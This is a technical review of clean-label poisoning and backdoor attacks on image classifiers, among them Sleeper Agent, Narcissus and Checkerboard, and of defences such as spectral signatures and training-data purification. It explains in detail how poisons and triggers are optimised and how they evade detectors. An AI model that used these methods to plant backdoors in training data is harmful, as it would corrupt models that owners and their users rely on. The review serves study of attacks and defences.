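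A model trained from scratch has no fixed features to match, but its training still follows gradients. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) bases a triggerless attack on this. If attackers could add the target photograph to the training set with the wrong label, each training step on it would push the weights towards the wrong answer. A clean-label attack doesn't allow wrong labels, so the attackers instead alter correctly labelled images until those images push the weights in nearly the same direction.

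Geiping and colleagues compared gradient matching with feature collision on networks trained from scratch, using 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images (1% of the training set). On ResNet-18, which has 18 layers, gradient matching succeeded in 90% of trials and feature collision in 1.25%. Feature collision reached 52.5% on a shallower network with a looser budget, so its failure on ResNet-18 seems to be partly due to depth.

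Souri and colleagues turned gradient matching into a backdoor attack, Sleeper Agent. The triggerless version has to change the model's answer for only one photograph that the attacker already has. Sleeper Agent has to change it for any source image with the patch, including images the attacker has never seen. Its two-level problem is

minimise over δ in Δ:  the average of L(T(x), t; θ′) over source images x

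where θ′ is the θ that minimises:  L(D(δ); θ)

Here t is the target label and T(x) is a source image with the patch. The set Δ allows changes to only M training images, each within the infinity-norm budget. The general two-level problem has a term for clean images in its upper line, but this one does not. The attack instead relies on the assumption that faint changes to a few correctly labelled images will do little damage to clean accuracy.

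Instead of solving this exactly, which would take too much computation, Sleeper Agent takes a surrogate model with weights θ and computes two gradients:

- g_train, the average gradient of the loss on the M poisoned images with their correct labels
- g_adv, the average gradient of the loss on patched source images with the target label

The attacker then changes the poisoned images to minimise the alignment loss

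A = 1 − (g_train · g_adv) / (‖g_train‖ ‖g_adv‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. A is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite.

### An example with two weights

Suppose a model has only two weights and the gradient of the attacker's loss is g_adv = (3, 4). The attacker's loss falls fastest when the weights move in the opposite direction, (−3, −4). The victim moves the weights by −0.01 × g_train, where g_train is the gradient of the loss on the training images. This changes the attacker's loss by about −0.01 × (g_train · g_adv).

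| Gradient of the training images | Cosine | A | Change in the attacker's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, −3) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.04 | −0.24 |
| (0.4, 0.3) | 0.96 | 0.04 | −0.024 |
| (−3, −4) | −1 | 2 | +0.25 |

Training on unaltered images with the gradient (4, −3) does not lower the attacker's loss. If faint changes to their pixels turn this gradient into (4, 3), the victim's ordinary training step lowers the attacker's loss along with the victim's own. The victim has used only correct labels and has no reason to suspect an attack.

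Geiping and colleagues chose the cosine, which ignores the gradients' length, because gradients vary so much in size during training that matching them exactly at every stage would be infeasible. They proved that if the victim's steps are small enough and the two gradients stay sufficiently aligned, every step lowers the attacker's loss. They assumed that the alignment lasts, but the attacker has optimised it at only one set of weights, and the victim starts from different ones. In their experiments, the average alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data but became negative on clean data.

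### Choosing the images and retraining the surrogate

The (0.4, 0.3) row of the table shows a weakness of the alignment loss. Images with this gradient score well on the loss but move the weights only a tenth as far as images with the gradient (4, 3). Sleeper Agent therefore runs the target class through the surrogate and uses the M images with the largest gradients as base images. These are usually hard for the surrogate to classify, so the choice resembles the search for hard base images in label-consistent attacks, but the purpose here is to move the weights further.

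The attacker trains the surrogate on clean data, but the victim will train on poisoned data, so the two models' weights may differ and the alignment may fail. Sleeper Agent therefore pauses the optimisation several times to retrain the surrogate on the current poisoned training set, then continues with the new weights. In the main CIFAR-10 experiments, the attacker takes 250 optimisation steps and retrains the surrogate four times.

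Souri and colleagues measured what each part adds, with 500 poisoned images (1%) and a budget of 16/255:

| Version of the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Patch always in the bottom right corner | 19.3% |
| Patch in random positions | 34.0% |
| Random positions and retraining | 59.4% |
| Random positions and image selection | 63.5% |
| Random positions, retraining and image selection | 85.3% |

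Retraining and selection each add 25 to 30 points, and together they add 51. Two retraining rounds gave 70.7% and eight gave 86.5%, with little gain beyond four. During the victim's training, the alignment was much higher for the full attack than for the version without retraining and selection.

The attacker also has to allow for flips and crops. Geiping and colleagues found that the success rate of their triggerless attack fell from 100% to 32.5% when the victim augmented the images and the attacker had not planned for it. When the attacker applied random flips, shifts and crops while optimising, success rose to 91.25%. Sleeper Agent also augments the images during optimisation.

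### Results on CIFAR-10

In the main experiment, the attacker knew the victim's architecture but not its starting weights. The patch was a colourful 8 by 8 square, which covers 6.25% of a CIFAR-10 image. With 500 poisoned images (1% of the training set) and a budget of 16/255, the attack succeeded on 85.27% of patched source images on ResNet-18. The poisoned model's accuracy on clean images was 92.16%, compared with 92.31% for a model trained on clean data. On MobileNetV2 and VGG11, the attack success rates were 72.9% and 75.2%.

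The attack needs a few hundred images to work well. This is what the ResNet-18 models did with patched source images:

| Poisoned images | Target label | Correct label | Another wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (0.1%) | 24.71% | 61.04% | 14.25% |
| 100 (0.2%) | 49.76% | 40.07% | 10.17% |
| 250 (0.5%) | 72.48% | 22.77% | 4.75% |
| 400 (0.8%) | 81.44% | 15.88% | 2.68% |
| 500 (1%) | 85.27% | 12.96% | 1.77% |

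With ten classes, a patched image can get the correct label, the target label or one of eight others, so the success rate and the remaining accuracy don't add up to 100%. With 500 poisoned images, the model still classified 12.96% of patched source images correctly and gave 1.77% a wrong label other than the target. That last share is larger for weak attacks. With 50 poisoned images, counting every error as a success would give a success rate of 39%, when only 25% of patched source images received the target label.

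Souri and colleagues describe the success rate on a clean model as almost zero, so the patch doesn't act as an adversarial perturbation. This is as expected, because they chose its colours at random rather than optimising them. When they repeated the experiment with a different random patch in each of 24 runs, the attack's success rate averaged 82.1%.

The success rates behind these averages vary widely between pairs of classes. The standard error in those 24 runs was 5.8 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 28. Souri and colleagues say that most trials with four retraining rounds exceeded 95%, so a few failures must pull the average down. They suggest that some classes contain very large objects, which dominate the image even with the patch on it. An attacker who can choose the classes may succeed much more than 85% of the time, but one who can't may almost never succeed.

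The infinity-norm budget also matters far more here than with a frozen network. Halving it cut the success rate by more than half here, but lowered the 2019 attack's rate by only about two points. Without the victim's exact weights, the attacker seems to need larger changes to have a lasting effect.

Sleeper Agent does not require images from the target class. With base images from all ten classes, it succeeded 41.9% of the time with 500 images and 66.5% with 1,500 (3%). Feature collision could not work this way because it has to put the target label on features that resemble those of a patched source image.

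### Unknown networks and ImageNet

If the attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture, success depends heavily on the choice of surrogate. Poison made with a single ResNet-18 succeeded 29.1% of the time on MobileNetV2 and 32.0% on VGG11. Success averaged 53.6% across the three victims when the attacker used several surrogates of other architectures, and 73.3% when the surrogates included the victim's architecture. An attacker who can train several common networks therefore doesn't need to know which one the victim uses.

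On ImageNet, the attacker altered 0.05% of the training images, which Souri and colleagues give as 500. The attack succeeded on 44% of patched source images on ResNet-18 and 41% on MobileNetV2, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. The ResNet-18 success rate was 22% without retraining the surrogate, 27.3% with half as many poisoned images, and 28% with the smaller budget of 8/255.

On clean images, the poisoned models were less accurate than the clean models, by 1.9 points for ResNet-18 and 3.3 points for MobileNetV2. The poison may not be the cause, because the clean figures appear to come from public pretrained models, and the poisoned models followed a different training schedule.

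### What defences did to Sleeper Agent

A defender can't search the training set for a patch that isn't there. But poisoned images can still have unusual features, and the finished model still reacts to the patch. Souri and colleagues tried defences that use each of these, along with changes to the training itself, against 500 poisoned images at 16/255:

| Defence | What it does | Success rate | Clean accuracy |
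|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.3% | 92.2% |
| Spectral signatures | removes training images whose features stand out in a statistical test | 37.2% | 89.9% |
| Activation clustering | groups training images by the network's activity and removes suspicious groups | 15.2% | 72.4% |
| DP-SGD | adds noise to the gradients to limit the effect of any one image | 13.1% | 70.0% |
| Mixup | trains on blends of two images | 69.8% | 91.3% |
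| STRIP | overlays other pictures on a test image and rejects it if the prediction is too stable | 62.7% | 92.2% |
| Adversarial training | trains on perturbed images | 52.8% | 88.6% |

They conclude that the defences either leave much of the attack intact or reduce accuracy too much. That is true of most of the defences, but spectral signatures cut the attack's success rate by more than half while lowering accuracy by about two points, a loss some model owners would accept. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger from the finished model, did not identify the backdoored class in any experiment.

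Spectral signatures had done much worse against the 2019 attack. In each of ten pairs, the target class had 900 images, 100 of them poisoned, and the method removed 135. Random removal would have caught about 15 poisoned images. The defence caught none in eight pairs, 8 in another and 55 in the last, so in most cases the poisoned images looked more typical than the clean ones. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) compares each training image with its neighbours in feature space, which might work better against feature collision because a colliding image tends to lie among images of another class. Gradient matching doesn't need such a collision. Geiping and colleagues found that the features of their poisoned images were distributed like those of clean ones, and that filters did little better than guessing.

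### Generating the base images

Image selection is limited to images the attacker already has. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (Souri, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) creates new ones with a diffusion model, like Stable Diffusion. The method adjusts the image in two ways at each denoising step. One adjustment lowers a classifier's loss for the target class, so that the result shows, say, a recognisable dog. The other, much weaker, lowers Sleeper Agent's gradient-matching loss.

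This produces base images that are already close to useful poisons. The attacker then runs Sleeper Agent on them as usual, within the infinity-norm budget, and keeps only the images with the lowest loss.

The gain is largest where Sleeper Agent was weakest, with very few poisoned images:

| Setting | Sleeper Agent | With generated base images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 25 images (0.05%), 16/255 | 13.4% | 35.3% |
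| CIFAR-10, 50 images (0.1%), 16/255 | 29.1% | 47.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 50 images (0.1%), 8/255 | 6.9% | 12.9% |
| ImageNet, 100 images (0.008%), 16/255 | 3.5% | 14.0% |

The generated images did better in every setting, though each figure is an average over ten pairs of classes, and the original Sleeper Agent results show that such averages vary a lot. The advantage was smaller when the attacker had the wrong architecture. With 50 images made for ResNet-18, success rose from 15.7% to 39.6% on the closely related ResNet-34, but only from 11.2% to 12.6% on VGG11.

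Souri, Bansal and colleagues write that the attack gets past all seven defences they tried, but two of those defences weakened it considerably. Spectral signatures reduced its success rate from 47.7% to 16.2% and lowered clean accuracy by no more than about two points. Mixup roughly halved the success rate, to 24.4%, and lowered clean accuracy by only half a point.

To check the labels, they asked volunteers to sort 500 generated and 500 natural CIFAR-10 images into the ten classes. The volunteers gave the intended label to 96.8% of the generated images and 93% of the natural ones. This is good evidence that the labels are correct, but it doesn't show whether people could tell that the generated images were synthetic. The volunteers also saw only the base images, before the attacker added the final perturbation.

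Generated base images also make the budget less meaningful. The 16/255 limit applies to the distance from the generated image, but no limit applies to how the diffusion process first shapes that image to suit the attack. The attacker's main obstacle is the resources the method requires, since it needs a diffusion model trained on similar data and discards many of the images it makes.

### Sunglasses and tennis balls as hidden triggers

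Because a random square of colours would look odd held up to a camera, Dao and colleagues tested whether ordinary objects could serve as hidden triggers. They photographed ten volunteers with and without accessories such as sunglasses, and fine-tuned a network already trained on faces. The poisoned images were photographs of the target person without the accessory, altered so that the network would identify the source person as the target when the source person wore it.

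With 10% of the target person's photographs (a few dozen images) poisoned at 16/255, gradient matching succeeded 98% to 100% of the time on five pairs of people, with sunglasses as the trigger. Feature matching, the method of the 2019 attack, succeeded 0% to 87% of the time. Gradient matching therefore has an advantage even when the victim starts from a trained network. But for one of the five pairs, a model trained without poisoned images already made the intended mistake 26% of the time, probably because the target person wore similar eyeglasses in some photographs.

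Animal images were harder to attack. With a tennis ball as the trigger and cats as the source class, gradient matching succeeded only 10% to 36% of the time. Unlike sunglasses, which cover the eyes, a ball next to a cat leaves the cat in full view.

Dao and colleagues also looked at what the perturbations contain. They took poisoned images made with a loose budget of 32/255, labelled them as the source person and trained a new network on a dataset with no real photographs of that person. The network recognised 75% of that person's real photographs. When they amplified the perturbations, the shape of the accessory seemed to appear. The faint noise therefore carries traces of both the source class and the trigger, even though the trigger is not visible in the training images.

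Accidental activation is a problem again when the trigger is a real object. With a fake beard as the trigger, similar-looking objects on the source person set off the backdoor 50.8% of the time, and other people wearing the beard set it off 12.5% of the time. An extra term in the attacker's loss cut the rate for other people to 3.9% but barely changed the rate for similar-looking objects.

### A return to triggers in the training images

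*Silent Killer* keeps gradient matching but replaces the patch with a universal adversarial perturbation. Aligning the gradients of the poisoned images with those of source images that carry this perturbation greatly increased the attack's success rate. However, such a trigger can fool a clean model to some extent, so the random patches of Sleeper Agent give clearer evidence of a backdoor.

Recent clean-label attacks through image generators mostly put the trigger back in the training images. All five clean-label attacks tested in *Data-Chain Backdoor* do this, as does the 2026 attack by Xiang and colleagues, which hides its trigger in the generator's internal representation. An attacker has less reason to leave the trigger out if it is too faint to notice.

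### Does a visible patch at test time matter?

Sleeper Agent and the 2019 attack hide the patch until the attacker uses it. Saha and colleagues argue that, in practice, a trigger needs to be easy to apply more than it needs to be invisible. A faint full-image pattern requires control over nearly every pixel that reaches the model, while a patch can be a sticker. By the time anyone sees the patch, the victim has already trained and deployed the model.

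This is convincing when no person looks at the inputs, as with a car's camera or an automatic filter for uploaded pictures. It is much less convincing at a staffed security desk or building entrance, which Shafahi and colleagues give as examples of places where an attacker may be unable to alter the input. A guard would probably stop someone with a coloured square on their face. Sunglasses might pass, as Wenger and colleagues assumed when they chose everyday accessories as triggers, but a guard can ask people to take them off.

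A visible patch can also reveal the attack after its first use. An owner who stores the model's inputs can find the misclassified image, copy the patch from it and test whether it changes the model's answers on other images. That would confirm the backdoor and show which class it targets, but it would not lead directly to the poisoned images, because the patch does not appear in them.

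## Narcissus: a faint trigger optimised to look like the target class

The label-consistent attack and Sleeper Agent use a trigger unrelated to the target class, such as a square of random colours. Zeng and colleagues argue that this is why those attacks need so many poisoned images. Their attack, Narcissus, optimises the trigger until it strongly pushes a surrogate model towards predicting the target class. The attacker adds this one faint full-image pattern to a few correctly labelled images of that class, and later to any image they want the model to misclassify.

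### What the attacker knows

Sleeper Agent needs a surrogate model trained on all the victim's classes. Someone who contributes photographs of their own face to a face-recognition dataset, without knowing who else is in it, would struggle to train one. The Narcissus attacker has only examples of the target class and a general idea of the task, which is enough to collect similar images elsewhere. To attack CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues took these outside images from Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes.

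The attacker trains the surrogate on the outside images and then briefly on the target class. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 85.9% of the time without the target-class training, 97.4% with five passes over the target-class images and 83.8% with fifteen. Zeng and colleagues suggest that too many passes make the surrogate's loss on these images so low that the trigger can reduce it little further.

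### Pushing the image towards its label

Let D_t be the attacker's images of the target class t, and θ the surrogate's weights. The trigger is

δ* = the δ that minimises the sum of L(x + δ, t; θ) over x in D_t, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The label-consistent attack perturbs each image to raise this loss and then adds a patch, whereas Narcissus lowers the loss with a single pattern for all the images and uses no patch. Zeng and colleagues describe the pattern as pointing towards the inside of the target class. They argue that this direction depends mainly on the target-class images and less on a particular model's boundaries with other classes, so the attacker can find it without images from those classes.

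It may seem odd that this works. A model learns little from an image that it already classifies correctly, and the trigger makes the image even easier. A linear model shows how the trigger can still gain weight. Suppose the score for "bird" is w·x + c, and p is the resulting probability. Adding the trigger to an image changes its score by w·δ, so the backdoor works if w·δ is large. With a step size of η, training on one image changes w·δ as follows:

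| Training image | Change in w·δ |
|---|---|
| Clean bird | + η(1 − p)(x·δ) |
| Clean image of another class | − ηp(x·δ) |
| Bird with the trigger | + η(1 − p)(x·δ + ‖δ‖²) |

If δ is a random pattern, x·δ is about as large for birds as for other classes, so the effects of the clean images roughly cancel and only the poisoned images raise w·δ, through the term ‖δ‖². If δ resembles what distinguishes birds, x·δ is larger for birds, so the clean images also raise w·δ and the poisoned images need to contribute less. The term ‖δ‖² is the trigger's squared Euclidean length, which is larger for a full-image pattern than for a patch with the same budget.

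The correct label still weakens the attack when the model recognises the bird easily, because 1 − p is then small. Nguyen and colleagues found that Narcissus succeeded 13.1% of the time with easy base images, 56.2% with randomly chosen ones and 89.7% with hard ones. Real networks are not linear, however, and Zeng and colleagues leave a theoretical explanation of the attack's strength to future work.

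### Results with 3 to 50 poisoned images

Zeng and colleagues trained ResNet-18 victims from scratch on three datasets, with a training budget of 16/255:

| Dataset | Target class | Poisoned images | Narcissus | Best other clean-label attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | bird | 25 (0.05%) | 97.4% | 6.0% |
| PubFig (83 people) | one singer | 3 (0.024%) | 99.9% | 1.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | bullfrog | 50 (0.05%) | 85.8% | 4.0% |

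Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points. The surrogate didn't have to match the victim's architecture. Across nine pairings of three architectures on CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate ranged from 82% to 100%. The surrogate that classified clean images best also produced the best triggers.

The right-hand column shows that Narcissus can work with far fewer images than the other attacks, even though its attacker knows less about the data. It doesn't show that the other attacks fail in general, since the label-consistent attack and Sleeper Agent needed hundreds of CIFAR-10 images in their own papers.

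These success rates depend on tripling the trigger to 48/255 at test time, well above the training budget. Zeng and colleagues write that amplification improves the attack, but give no success rates for these three experiments without it.

Amplification also makes the control on a clean model more important. The paper lists success rates of 0.44% or less for clean models, but does not specify which attack's trigger produced them or at what strength.

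Zeng and colleagues also made a version for cameras, an 8 by 8 patch optimised to survive rotation and changes of colour. When they showed it on a phone screen next to objects, without amplification, the model classified the objects as "bullfrog". A white square and a patch of random noise did not have this effect. The evidence is a video demonstration, with no measured success rate.

### Why later tests found lower success rates

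In *PureGen*, Bhat and colleagues measured an average success rate of only 43.95% for Narcissus on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 33.6 points. They used the same architecture but changed nearly everything else:

| | Zeng and colleagues | Bhat and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Budget in training | 16/255 | 8/255 |
| Strength at test time | 48/255 | 8/255 |
| Poisoned images | 25 (0.05%) | 500 (1%) |
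| Target class | bird | average over all ten |
| Success rate | 97.4% | 43.95% |

Averaging over classes explains part of the gap. The attack succeeded 93.6% of the time on its best class, so the other nine averaged about 38%. The smaller budget explains more of it. In another set of runs with 500 images, Bhat and colleagues measured an average success rate of 40.3% at 8/255 and 83.6% at 16/255. The standard deviation fell from 38.6 to 12.1 points, so the choice of class matters much less at the larger budget.

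That leaves about 14 points to be explained by the lack of amplification and any remaining effect of averaging, but the two experiments don't show how much each contributes. Bhat and colleagues also used 20 times as many poisoned images, which should have helped the attack. With only 25 poisoned images, amplification may matter much more.

Yang and colleagues re-tested Narcissus while developing their own attack, Checkerboard. With 20 poisoned images at 10/255, it succeeded only 0.5% of the time, and 1.0% when they raised the trigger to 15/255 at test time. Zeng and colleagues had reported about 31% with 25 images at 2/255. Their trigger would reach only 6/255 even if tripled at test time, so neither the budget nor amplification can explain why Yang and colleagues' results were lower. The difference must come mainly from the target class, which was aeroplane instead of bird, or from details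 of the reproduction. With 500 images and the attack's published settings, Yang and colleagues measured 50.1%. The original 97.4% is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker could expect on another class, because it was measured on one class in one set-up.

### Defences that look for the trigger

Narcissus held up well against defences that repair a trained model. Neural Cleanse flagged no class as backdoored, probably because it looks for a small, localised trigger. Fine-pruning, which removes neurons that are inactive on clean images and then retrains the rest, lowered the attack's success rate from 97.1% to 90.8% at best.

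Anti-backdoor learning looks for training images whose loss falls unusually early. It failed to find the Narcissus images in the poisoned CIFAR-10 set, even though their trigger is designed to lower the loss. Of the 500 images it isolated, only three were birds, and none of those carried the trigger.

A detector that looks for high-frequency patterns (rapid changes from pixel to pixel) did much better, catching every image with the trigger. Zeng and colleagues then restricted the trigger to smoother patterns, which cut the detection rate to 59%. But the smoother trigger needed 400 poisoned images (0.8%) to reach 90.3% success, and clean accuracy was 93.2%, compared with 95.6% for a clean model.

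The Narcissus trigger has turned out to be much easier to remove from the images before training than from a model that has already learned it. In the 2023 published version, Zeng and colleagues conclude that attempts to remove the trigger inevitably hurt the model's accuracy first, because the trigger's features are as durable as those of the target class. That may be true once the model has learned the trigger.

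### Purifying the training images

Purification passes every training image through a process that should keep the picture but remove faint patterns, without identifying which images are poisoned.

*PureGen* offers two versions. The energy-based version uses a network G that gives each image a number, its energy, which is lower for more natural-looking images. It changes the image in small steps of size h:

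new x = x − h∇G(x) + √(2h) · random noise

The middle term makes the image more natural, and the noise helps wash out the trigger. Bhat and colleagues stop after 150 steps because too many steps would start to destroy the image. At about that point, the purified image becomes closer to the clean original than to the poisoned image.

The other version adds noise to the image for 75 steps, which obscures the faint pattern, and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. This works better against strong triggers but loses more of the original picture. It is also slower, taking 4,181 seconds for CIFAR-10 compared with 923 for the energy-based version.

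In *PureVQ-GAN*, Branch and colleagues use a bottleneck instead of many small steps. An encoder turns the image into an 8 by 8 grid of vectors and replaces each with the nearest vector in a codebook of 512 learned in advance. A decoder then rebuilds the image from the grid. Each codebook choice takes 9 bits, so the grid holds 576 bits, compared with 24,576 in the original file. The decoder has to fill in most of the fine detail from what it has learned about natural images, so the trigger should be lost. During training, another network is trained to distinguish rebuilt images from real ones, which keeps the rebuilt images from becoming blurry. The method needs only one pass per image, and Branch and colleagues report that it is over 50 times faster than the iterative methods.

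JPEG compression works similarly. It represents small blocks of the image as sums of wave patterns and stores the finest waves only roughly.

### The 2025 comparison

Branch and colleagues compared these methods on Narcissus with 500 poisoned images at 8/255. All the figures except their own match those of Bhat and colleagues from the year before:

| Defence | Success rate (standard deviation) | Clean accuracy |
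|---|---|---|
| None | 43.95% (33.6) | 94.9% |
| EPIc | 27.31% (34.0) | 82.2% |
| FrieNDs | 8.32% (22.3) | 91.0% |
| JPEG | 1.78% (1.2) | 92.9% |
| PureGen, diffusion | 1.64% (0.8) | 91.0% |
| PureGen, energy-based | 1.39% (0.8) | 92.9% |
| PureVQ-GAN | 1.64% (0.9) | 94.6% |

EPIc drops training images whose gradients are isolated from the others, and FrieNDs adds specially optimised noise to every image.

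The four lowest success rates are within half a percentage point of each other, too close to rank, and a clean model's ordinary mistakes could account for much of what remains. The methods differ more clearly in clean accuracy, where PureVQ-GAN does best. But Branch and colleagues gave it an advantage by training it on the same CIFAR-10 images that it then purified, while Bhat and colleagues trained PureGen on other photographs. PureVQ-GAN also purifies the test images, so its 1.64% doesn't show whether the trained model would still respond to an intact trigger.

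PureGen doesn't alter the test images, so its results also serve as a rough control for Narcissus. A network trained on purified images is tested on images with the full trigger, yet it gives the attacker's label less than 2% of the time. At 8/255, then, the trigger does little by itself, and most of the 43.95% comes from the poison. These results don't show how much a trigger at 48/255 does by itself, or how well purification works against an amplified trigger, which might still activate any faint traces of the pattern left in the training images.

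JPEG did as well as the energy-based version of PureGen on both measures and needed almost no computation, but it is less dependable. The table shows results for JPEG at quality 75. At quality 85, which keeps more detail, the attack still succeeded 43% of the time on the class where it worked best. On the CINIC-10 dataset, the attack's average success rate was 18.9% against JPEG at quality 75, compared with 7.7% against the energy-based version of PureGen and 4.8% against the diffusion version.

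### What purification assumes

Purification assumes that the trigger is faint and that enough of the target class is clean. Bhat and colleagues tested stronger poison, again without amplification:

| Poisoned images and budget | No defence | JPEG, quality 25 | PureGen, diffusion | PureGen, energy-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (1%), 8/255 | 40.3% | 1.8% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| 500 (1%), 16/255 | 83.6% | 11.9% | 5.2% | 7.4% |
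| 5,000 (10%), 8/255 | 96.3% | 17.0% | 6.4% | 52.5% |
| 5,000 (10%), 16/255 | 99.4% | 79.3% | 69.4% | 77.5% |

The last two rows are extreme cases in which every image of the target class carries the trigger. The second row is closer to the original attack because it uses the same training budget, and purification still removes most of the effect in that row.

A trigger can also survive purification if it looks less like added noise. Xiang and colleagues put their trigger into an image generator's internal representation and tested it against DataElixir, a diffusion-based purifier. The attack's success rate fell only from 98.3% to 78.3% on CIFAR-10, and from 72.4% to 51.2% on a ten-class ImageNet set.

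The purifier also needs training data, and Branch and colleagues rely on about 99% of theirs being clean. Bhat and colleagues trained PureGen on images that all carried Narcissus triggers, and it usually still worked. The exception was the energy-based version when both its training data and the victim's contained triggers of 16/255. In that case, the attack succeeded 17.7% of the time.

The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of reported tests against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the purifier and optimises the trigger to survive it. Neither Bhat and colleagues nor Branch and colleagues report such a test. Branch and colleagues write that attackers "cannot bypass" the bottleneck, but they tested it only on poison that wasn't designed to bypass it. Zeng and colleagues had already evaded a frequency detector by making their trigger smoother, and Yang and colleagues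 made a coarser version of their own trigger that survived JPEG compression.

Research on purifying test images against adversarial examples gives another reason for caution. *ADBM* (2024) found that earlier adaptive tests of DiffPure, a diffusion-based purifier, were too weak, and built a stronger attack that follows gradients through the entire purification process. Defences against poisoned training data can also be tested adaptively. *ECLIPSE* (2024), which proposes a diffusion-based defence against poison that lowers overall accuracy, reports that the defence withstood an adaptive attack.

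## Checkerboard: a trigger derived by formula

Checkerboard, an attack from May 2026, uses a trigger that makes each pixel slightly brighter or slightly darker, alternating like the squares of a chessboard. The trigger is the same for every dataset and target class. Yang and colleagues derived the pattern from a general assumption about photographs. Narcissus needs a surrogate model and outside photographs to optimise its trigger, but Checkerboard needs neither.

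### A fixed wave pattern

Fixed patterns on correctly labelled images were not new. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, added a sinusoid to photographs of German traffic signs. In an image m pixels wide, it changes every pixel in column j by

v(j) = Δ sin(2πfj/m)

The striped trigger has a strength Δ of 20 and a frequency f of 6, so it adds six faint vertical stripes to the image, each at most 20 steps brighter or darker than the original. The trigger for MNIST digits is a ramp, which brightens the image gradually from left to right. The digits have an almost uniform dark background, so a network can easily detect a ramp too gentle for people to notice. The ramp did not work on the traffic signs, whose backgrounds vary too much.

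These attacks needed many poisoned images. With 4 as the target digit, Barni and colleagues had to poison 40% of the fours (about 2,400 images, or 4% of the training set) to reach a success rate of 69%. Poisoning 20% of the fours gave only 23%. With 40% poisoned, doubling the ramp's strength at test time raised the success rate to 88%. On traffic signs, they poisoned about 200 images (roughly 1.25%) and often needed a much stronger sinusoid at test time. Even then, they averaged the success rate over only the seven classes that were easiest to attack.

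The reason is the same as for the patches of Turner and colleagues. The labels are correct, so a network can recognise a four without learning the ramp. Barni and colleagues left the search for a better pattern to future work.

### The direction in which photographs vary least

A faint pattern is easier to learn if it stands out from the ordinary differences between images. In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) proved that, for mislabelled poison and normally distributed data, the best trigger of a given Euclidean length points in the direction in which the clean data vary least. If the data don't vary at all in some direction, even an arbitrarily small trigger in that direction works. The dark background of MNIST comes close to that case, which may be why such a gentle ramp worked there.

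Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, proved a similar result for a linear model, also with changed labels. They saw the same tendency in ResNet-18 networks trained on two CIFAR-10 classes.

Yang and colleagues applied the principle to clean labels and an infinity-norm budget. Let δ be the trigger pattern, with one number between −1 and 1 for each pixel value, and let α be its strength. The poisoned image is x + αδ, so no value changes by more than α. Now imagine adding the trigger to every clean image and asking how well a linear classifier could separate the triggered images from the clean ones. One measure is the squared distance between the two groups' average scores, divided by the sum of their variances. For the best possible linear classifier, it equals

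separability = (α²/2) · δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

Σ is the covariance matrix of the clean images. Its diagonal entries give the variance of each pixel value across images, and the other entries describe how strongly two pixel values vary together. δᵀ is δ written as a row. Σ⁻¹, the inverse of Σ, gives the most weight to directions in which the images vary least.

Suppose an image has only two pixels, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Brightening both by α shifts their sum by 2α, but the sum already has variance 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8. Brightening one by α and darkening the other by α shifts their difference by 2α, and the difference has variance of only 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2.

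| Change | Pattern δ | δᵀΣ⁻¹δ |
|---|---|---|
| Both pixels brighter | (1, 1) | 4/3.8 = 2/1.9, or about 1.05 |
| One brighter, one darker | (1, −1) | 4/0.2 = 2/0.1 = 20 |

The two patterns have the same infinity norm and the same Euclidean length, but the second is 19 times as separable. The first would have to be about 4.4 times as strong to be equally separable.

### From two pixels to a chessboard

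For CIFAR-10, Σ has 3,072 rows and columns, and the attacker would need the training images to estimate it. Yang and colleagues avoid this with two simplifications.

Yang and colleagues change a pixel's red, green and blue values by the same amount, so the trigger alters only brightness. Without this restriction, the formula may produce colour shifts that leave brightness unchanged, because photographs vary even less in that way. They argue that such shifts would affect a network's first layer less, because its filters respond mainly to changes in brightness.

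They also assume that photographs are smooth. In their model, each pixel tends to resemble the pixels above, below, left and right of it, and has no direct link to any others. If gᵢ is the pattern's value at pixel i, the part of the score that depends on the arrangement of light and dark is then proportional to

the sum of (gᵢ − gⱼ)² over all pairs of neighbouring pixels

A pair contributes at most 4, when one pixel is +1 and the other is −1. A chessboard pattern has +1 where the row and column numbers add up to an even number and −1 elsewhere, so every pair reaches this maximum. Yang and colleagues prove that only this pattern and its reverse are optimal under the model. A 32 by 32 image has 1,984 neighbouring pairs, so the chessboard scores 7,936. At the same peak strength, a sinusoid with six waves across the image scores only about 600, because its value changes gradually from one pixel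 to the next.

### Results with 20 poisoned images

Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch and used the trigger at the same strength in training and at test time:

| Dataset | Poisoned images | Strength | Success, first class as target | Success across targets | Clean accuracy (clean model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 (0.04%) | 10/255 | 95.72% | 90–97% | 94.6% (94.1%) |
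| CIFAR-100 | 50 (0.1%) | 10/255 | 96.39% | 96–100% | 76.7% (76.8%) |
| CelebA | 20 (0.012%) | 10/255 | 100% | 100% | 79.2% (79.5%) |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 520 (0.4%) | 16/255 | 83.76% | 79–88% | 69.9% (70.3%) |

CelebA contains photographs of faces, sorted here into eight classes by make-up, smile and whether the mouth is open. Yang and colleagues suggest that the attack does so well on this dataset because faces have smooth surfaces.

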